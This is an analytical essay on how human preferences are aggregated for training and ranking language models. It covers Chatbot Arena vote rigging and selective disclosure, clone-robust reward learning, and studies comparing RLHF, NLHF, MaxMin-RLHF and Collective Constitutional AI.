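The best evidence of manipulation concerns public leaderboards, where a high rank brings a company customers and publicity. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Rigging only the comparisons that include the favored model is inefficient, and earlier work had found that gaining one place could take more than 10,000 votes. But Chatbot Arena fits all the scores together, so votes on other models also affect the favored model's score. Attacks that exploited this could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

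*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) finds that roughly a thousand votes can alter a simulated leaderboard without bot protection or similar defenses. The researchers worked with the site's operators on countermeasures and estimate that these make attacks substantially more expensive. The operators were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. Both make fake votes harder to cast without changing how the site combines votes.

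Companies can also raise their scores without casting a vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high.

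Some of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely, and they raised this with the operators in November 2024. The next month, the operators published a policy committing them to consistent sampling, but Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued.

The leaderboard can affect training as well as publicity. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as a risk that models will overfit to the leaderboard instead of improving overall.

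Submitting the same model twice can help its developer even if every score is public and every voter is honest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each copy to a lottery ticket, because each gets its own random set of votes. At the time, the top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, so models next to each other in the ranking differed by less than half a percentage point on average. A win rate based on 5,000 votes has a typical error of 0.7 points, so luck can easily change a model's rank.

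Their remedy is to make each company rank its own models. If the votes put any of those models in a different order, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores higher, it keeps its score. If copy 2 scores higher, both get copy 1's score. Either way the company's best score is copy 1's, so the second copy doesn't give it another chance at a higher score, provided the company can't see the votes before choosing the order. Adding a copy may still help slightly because it changes the other models' opponents, but this possible gain shrinks as votes accumulate.

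### Paraphrases as extra candidates

More votes would eventually eliminate the lottery-ticket effect, but duplicate responses can distort a reward model even with unlimited data. Duplicates can arise by accident, since language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding such clones shouldn't change an election's result. The Borda rule violates this requirement, and standard reward learning has the same problem because its scores put responses in the same order as the Borda rule.

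In the example of five people choosing a color, suppose a "red" reply and a "blue" reply face the same opponents. Against a reply that says red or blue, "blue" gets 10 percentage points more support than "red". Against a reply that says green, "red" gets 40 points more, because everyone prefers red to green and only 60% prefer blue to green. "Red" therefore has higher average support only if more than a fifth of the opposing replies say green.

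If the starting model writes "Red", "Green" and "Blue" equally often, a third of the replies say green and "red" wins. If it instead writes four versions of the blue reply ("Blue", "I'd pick blue", "Blue, definitely" and "My choice is blue") for every one "Red" and one "Green", only a sixth say green and "blue" wins. A maximal lottery would choose blue in both cases.

Duplicates can change the result of pairwise comparisons only when there are at least three kinds of response. If 60% of people want a secular reply to a message about grief and 40% want a religious one, every secular reply beats every religious one by 60 to 40, and copies of the same reply split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model fits these figures exactly, however many copies there are. When people pick the best of three, duplicates can change the result even with two kinds of response. If people see two secular replies and one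 religious reply, 30% pick each secular reply and 40% pick the religious one, so a standard model would give the minority's choice the highest score. Xu and colleagues examined this kind of flaw in their 2023 paper *RLHF and IIA* (IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives) and found it mild under standard pairwise training.

### Giving less weight to similar responses

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard loss isn't robust to near-duplicate responses, and propose a weighted one. They treat each response as a point in a space of possible responses, and weight it by the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses, so near-duplicates split a weight instead of each counting in full.

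In one of their examples, the space is a square and the responses sit at three of its corners:

| Response | Weight before adding a clone | Weight after adding a clone |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the clone | – | 0.395 |

The clone takes most of the weight of the response most similar to it, and the other weights hardly change. The fitted scores then follow a weighted Borda count. If the four "blue" replies together had the weight of a single color, "red" would win again.

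Procaccia and colleagues tried this on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard loss, descriptions of romance had the highest average score, but adding clones to the data gave descriptions of art the highest average. Under the weighted loss, adding clones left the averages roughly the same. The researchers say that ordinary answers to this prompt might not fall into such distinct categories, and they don't claim to show how often clones distort results in practice.

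The method also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Procaccia and colleagues used distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Their proof assumes that people value nearby responses about equally. But "you can take this with alcohol" and "you can't take this with alcohol" differ by only one word, and a measure that placed them close together would reduce the weight of an important comparison. A response far from all the others would get a large weight, even if it were nonsense. Whether a secular and a religious reply to grief are two versions of the same comfort or two different answers is partly a judgment about values, and the choice of distance measure would settle it without a vote.

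Reweighting may also conflict with the advice to collect comparisons on the model's own responses, because giving common answers less weight makes the data less like what the starting model writes.

The proof also requires many comparisons of every pair of responses, but developers often use each response only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option. This gives each option more comparisons, but someone still has to decide which responses count as similar.

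## Whether changing the aggregation rule changes trained models

Duplicates, cycles and overruled majorities affect users only if a different aggregation rule would have produced a noticeably different model. The most direct test is to change only the rule and compare the trained models.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran such a test on a very small problem. They invented populations with preferences among red, blue and green, drew 2,048 comparisons from each population, and trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favorite color. They trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimization, a relative of NLHF that rewards an answer for being preferred over the model's other answers.

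With the five people from the earlier example, the RLHF copy almost always answered "red" and the self-play copy almost always answered "blue". When green was not an option, both answered "blue". When preferences formed a cycle, the self-play copy gave each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF copy always answered "green", which had no more support than the others.

Theory predicted these results, so the rule almost certainly caused them. Changing the rule can evidently reverse a model's answer, but the researchers picked populations on which the rules disagree, so we can't tell from this test how often that would happen with real people.

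### Real rankings of films

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) includes a test on real preferences, though it concerns films and involves no language model. The researchers took 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, and drew 100,000 comparisons from them in each of 50 runs. RLHF's choice beat a randomly drawn film 77.8% of the time, and NLHF's did 77.1% of the time.

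The test favored RLHF, because a film's win rate against a random film is its Borda score, which RLHF maximizes under these conditions. The small size of RLHF's lead over NLHF is therefore more informative than the lead itself. The researchers also tested an adjustable rule that, at one extreme, approaches a Condorcet method, meaning one that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. At that extreme, its win rate matched RLHF's to four digits, so the two probably chose the same film. The Borda winner and the majority's choice also coincided in most of the national elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied.

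The rules differed more in how much a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with a shared favorite film could raise that film's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, but by only 1.2 points under NLHF.

### Giving each group its share

The adjustable rule in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* starts from a different goal, which is to give each option a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. People who rank an option first vote for it in every comparison, so they can't be a larger share of the population than the smallest share of votes it ever gets. Write s(y) for that smallest share. The rule sets

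probability of y = s(y) / (sum of s over all options)

For the five people and three colors, red's smallest share is 40% (against blue), blue's is 60%, and green's is zero because everyone prefers red to it. The model would therefore answer "blue" 60% of the time and "red" 40% of the time, which matches people's first choices exactly. The match is usually less close when there are more options.

This rule made a large difference on the film rankings. Its win rate was only 59.9%, but the worst-treated group's favorite got 49% of its proportional share on average, while some groups' favorites got nothing under RLHF and NLHF.

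The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared the proportional rule with DPO, which has the same ideal solution as RLHF. All the preferences were simulated. One dataset had 1,000 artificial raters with random tastes in colors. For the other datasets, GPT-4.1 simulated groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles by comparing responses to ordinary instructions for them, and it also classified the trained models' answers.

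| Simulated disagreement | Win rate over original model, DPO | Win rate, proportional rule | Worst group's part of its proportional share, DPO | Worst group's part, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 85.7% | 61.6% | 0% | 9% |
| Expertise | 77.0% | 76.1% | 13% | 14% |
| Style | 84.8% | 84.0% | 38% | 50% |

The aggregation rule changed the win rate by less than a percentage point on ordinary instructions. It noticeably helped the worst-off group when the disagreement was about style, but hardly helped when the disagreement was about expertise. Errors in GPT-4.1's classification may have hidden part of the effect.

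DPO also trains differently from the proportional method, so some of the gap could come from optimization. But the researchers varied the rule within their own method while keeping the training procedure the same. When they moved the rule partway toward the majority's choice, the worst group's figure for style fell from 50% to 36%, and the win rate rose from 84.0% to 85.3%. The rule therefore probably produced most of that change.

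### NLHF against RLHF on summaries

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which introduced NLHF, compares it with RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same model and used the same dataset of human comparisons. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, then judged which summaries were better.

The researchers trained several versions of NLHF. In each, the policy tries to beat an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting model, and the versions differ in the blend:

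| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | How often PaLM 2 preferred the result to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

The best NLHF version's lead over RLHF is too large to be chance in the judging, which had a margin of error of about 2.3 points. But it beat pure self-play by almost as much, even though self-play is designed to find the same kind of solution and used the same preference model. A technical setting therefore mattered about as much as the choice between NLHF and RLHF.

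The two methods also used different learned judges. NLHF's preference model agreed with people on about 78% of test comparisons, and RLHF's reward model on about 76%. The researchers say that this makes a fair comparison difficult and that they weren't trying to show that either method is better.

Self-play also illustrates the skeptics' worry about imperfect scores. It beat RLHF by 74.1% to 25.9% on the objective it was trained to maximize, which includes the penalty for drift, but PaLM 2 preferred its summaries less than half the time.

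Summaries are also a poor test of a voting rule's effect, because people mostly agree about them. In a set of Reddit summaries that several people had judged, 84% of raters on average sided with the majority, compared with 63% in MultiPref. And because PaLM 2 is the only judge, its scores reflect one set of tastes and may not show whether one rule serves a divided public better than another.

### Putting the worst-off group first

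In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Their method starts with two reward models and assigns each rater to the one that better predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During training, the method keeps checking which group gets the lower average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

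The size of a group does not affect the result under this rule. Suppose secular and religious users each value only their own kind of reply to a message about grief, and value it equally. The model would give each kind of reply half the time, whether religious users were 40% of the population or 4%.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, an openly available language model, on preferences that GPT-4 simulated for three pairs of opposed groups. GPT-4 also judged the results on 50 prompts. For comparison, they trained standard RLHF models on data with different proportions of the two groups. The figures below are averages over the three pairs:

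| Method | Win rate over original model, group A | Win rate over original model, group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| RLHF, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| RLHF, ten A raters for each B rater | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by nearly 12 points over the model trained on lopsided data, without lowering the majority's. But the paper describes an even split among the raters whose data MaxMin-RLHF used, so the fairer comparison is with RLHF on equal groups, where the gain is 4.3 points. That could be luck, because a single win rate measured on only 50 prompts has a typical error of about seven points.

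The composition of the data had a much clearer effect. With an even split, a single reward model predicted group B's choices correctly 70% of the time. When group B was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy on its choices fell to 42% under the same training rule. A developer who recruited more people from group B, or gave their answers more weight, could recover much of that loss without changing the rule.

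The result of a smaller experiment with GPT-2 is even harder to attribute to the aggregation rule. In it, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and didn't mind about length, while 20% wanted short reviews. Standard RLHF produced long positive reviews, and MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. But any sensible voting rule should rank a short positive review above an equally positive long one if some raters prefer it and none object. The standard model probably wrote long reviews because it had learned the preferences badly, not because the majority had outvoted the minority.

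The rule also needs information that comparisons don't provide. Adding ten points to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it could make that group always look better off. The developer therefore has to decide how to put the two groups' rewards on a common scale before the method can find the worst-off group.

### Several reward models that match the split

A developer can avoid choosing between groups at the scoring stage by keeping several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairwise calibration, which requires the share of reward models that score response A above response B to match the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, three out of five equally weighted reward models should score A higher.

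The method works without a record of which rater gave which answer. It trains one reward model on the recorded shares, measures how far that model's choices are from them, and trains the next to correct the difference. After each addition, it adjusts the weight of every model. The researchers prove that a small set of models is enough for a good approximation, and that leaving out reward models that represent extreme views reduces accuracy only slightly.

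Researchers trained eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets. Three of the datasets, MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, contain human judgments, and the fourth uses scores from other models. On new prompts, two to four reward models together matched the recorded splits in judgments better than any single reward model that always sides with one response could. The improvement leveled off at about six models.

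That baseline is weaker than it sounds. On a pair that splits 60 to 40 in favor of A, a reward model that just picks A has a squared error of 0.16, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the 60% exactly by scoring A 0.41 points above B. The advantage of using several models is that each can represent a coherent point of view, and measuring how well they match the splits doesn't test that.

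Calibration also reproduces meaningless splits among raters. If 40% of them clicked carelessly on the shorter answer, the method will search for a reward model that scores short answers higher. The researchers didn't train any policies, so they couldn't test whether users were more satisfied. They had each reward model rank 100 responses to 50 prompts. The rankings differed, as one would hope, but that doesn't show that each ranking appeals to some group of people.

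### A test that could detect the difference

In none of these experiments did people from a divided population use the trained models and say which one they liked better. Such a test could easily miss the effect of a rule. Take the earlier invented numbers, in which changing the rule alters 2% of outputs and 60% of people prefer the new ones. If the models are otherwise the same, the new one wins

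0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 60% = 50.2%

of comparisons. To distinguish that from 50% with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 250,000 judgments on random prompts.

On the affected prompts, about 100 judgments would be enough to distinguish 60% from 50%. A researcher could therefore apply both rules to the same list of responses, find the prompts where the results differ, and collect new judgments only on those. People outside the original panel should provide these judgments, with enough from each group to show who gains and who loses. This would measure how often the rules disagree and what people think of the result. The researcher would still need to train a model with each rule to see whether the difference remains after training.

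### Finer ratings and better estimates

Before choosing between responses, a developer has to estimate what the population thinks from a limited number of raters. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) found in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* that whether a more sophisticated method than averaging can do this with fewer raters depends on how detailed their answers are.

They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. One question was about how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives. The researchers used answers from up to 20 of these people to predict the spread of answers among the other 19. They compared a simple average, adjusted toward the typical spread, with a small neural network trained on the same people's answers to other questions. They also converted the answers to coarser scales:

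| Scale | Reduction in people needed to match the simple average |
|---|---|
| 2 points | Very small (17 people instead of 18) |
| 5 points | 44% |
| 11 points | 54% |

The network can learn, for instance, that one rater is harsher than most, so a mildly negative answer from that rater suggests that others will be positive. The simple average predicts the share of people who answer below some point on the scale using only whether each rater answered below it. On a two-point scale, there is little else to use, so the network has almost no advantage.

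For ordinary binary comparisons, this suggests that refined estimation gains little. But many developers already collect finer information by asking raters how much better one response is, then reduce the answer to a plain preference before training. With losses closer to those used for reward models, the network needed 29% fewer people when they answered on a five-point scale. The saving was 20% in an example with 10,000 items, after Kagrecha and colleagues counted the extra answers needed to train the network.

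These results don't show that a different voting rule is better, because the network predicts what people would say and the developer still has to decide what to do when they disagree. The people were describing themselves instead of judging chatbot responses, and the researchers trained no language model. The network relied on learning the habits of particular raters, so a developer whose raters change from week to week would need a more complicated version.

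### Public votes on written principles

Developers can also let people vote on principles instead of responses. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,002 adults in the United States. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add their own statements after voting on at least 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.

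Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of one group agreed with it by the corresponding chance for the other group. This can rank statements differently than a simple count of approvals would. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 40% of the small group has 73% approval overall and scores 0.36. A statement with 70% support in both groups has less approval overall but scores 0.49.

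A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, so at least 72% of each group had to agree with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. That is only loosely right, because a majority of all participants wasn't enough, and a minority could block a statement if it was large and distinctive enough to form its own group. A minority that the software didn't identify as a group had no such protection. The formula also weights votes unequally, because each person in the smaller group has more influence on the score.

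The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's standard constitution. They chose this cut-off, rather than one based on the votes, to make training more likely to succeed and the two models easier to compare.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the standard one. The first model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did about as well as the second at language, mathematics, and being helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the first tended to reframe the matter positively where the second refused.

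This comparison can't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, because the people, the principles and the rule all changed at once. Huang and colleagues didn't train a third model on the statements with the highest overall approval, but they published the votes, so anyone can check which principles would have changed. Since the median statement scored 0.70, many were probably close enough to the cut-off for another rule to change whether they were included.

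Still, the choice of participants and questions probably mattered more than the formula. Moderation removed most of the statements before the formula ranked them, and the researchers found relatively little polarization among the participants. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution can't give a model that ability. They also solved the problem of clones by reading the statements and merging those that repeated an idea, so that repetition wouldn't give it extra weight.

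OpenAI's 2025 consultation gave the public a less direct role. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked responses to value-sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, reported that the two largely agreed, and revised some passages where they didn't. The company decided which changes to make. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority, so a guarantee about the rule for combining their rankings would not have applied to the final text.

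### How developers choose a rule

Published accounts suggest that developers rarely choose a training rule for the axioms it satisfies. Those that train on majority labels are in effect using the Copeland rule, but they do it to remove noise, as Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* says that many machine learning systems apply social choice mechanisms "often implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny". But companies keep much of their training private, so one could have compared rules carefully without saying so.

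One explanation is that satisfying the guarantees makes little difference to the trained model. AI companies compete with each other and test many changes to their training methods. Switching between raw votes and majority labels takes very little work, so if it made a model noticeably better, some company would probably have discovered this and kept the change. The nearly identical win rates on films and the small differences on ordinary instructions fit this explanation.

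The other is that developers lose little by ignoring the guarantees. Suppose a change of rule would greatly improve a chatbot for 5% of users and make it very slightly worse for everyone else. A company that selects models by overall win rate would reject the change, even if average satisfaction rose. Win rate can also favor the usual rule, as it did with the films, where it was itself a Borda score. Users who lose out may not know that another rule would have served them better, and may have no better chatbot to switch to.

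These explanations predict different results for particular groups. If the guarantees make no difference in practice, changing the rule should leave every group about as satisfied as before. If they do make a difference and developers are overlooking it, some groups should become much more satisfied while the overall win rate hardly changes. In the simulations, disagreement over style produced the second pattern and disagreement over expertise produced the first, but GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences in both.
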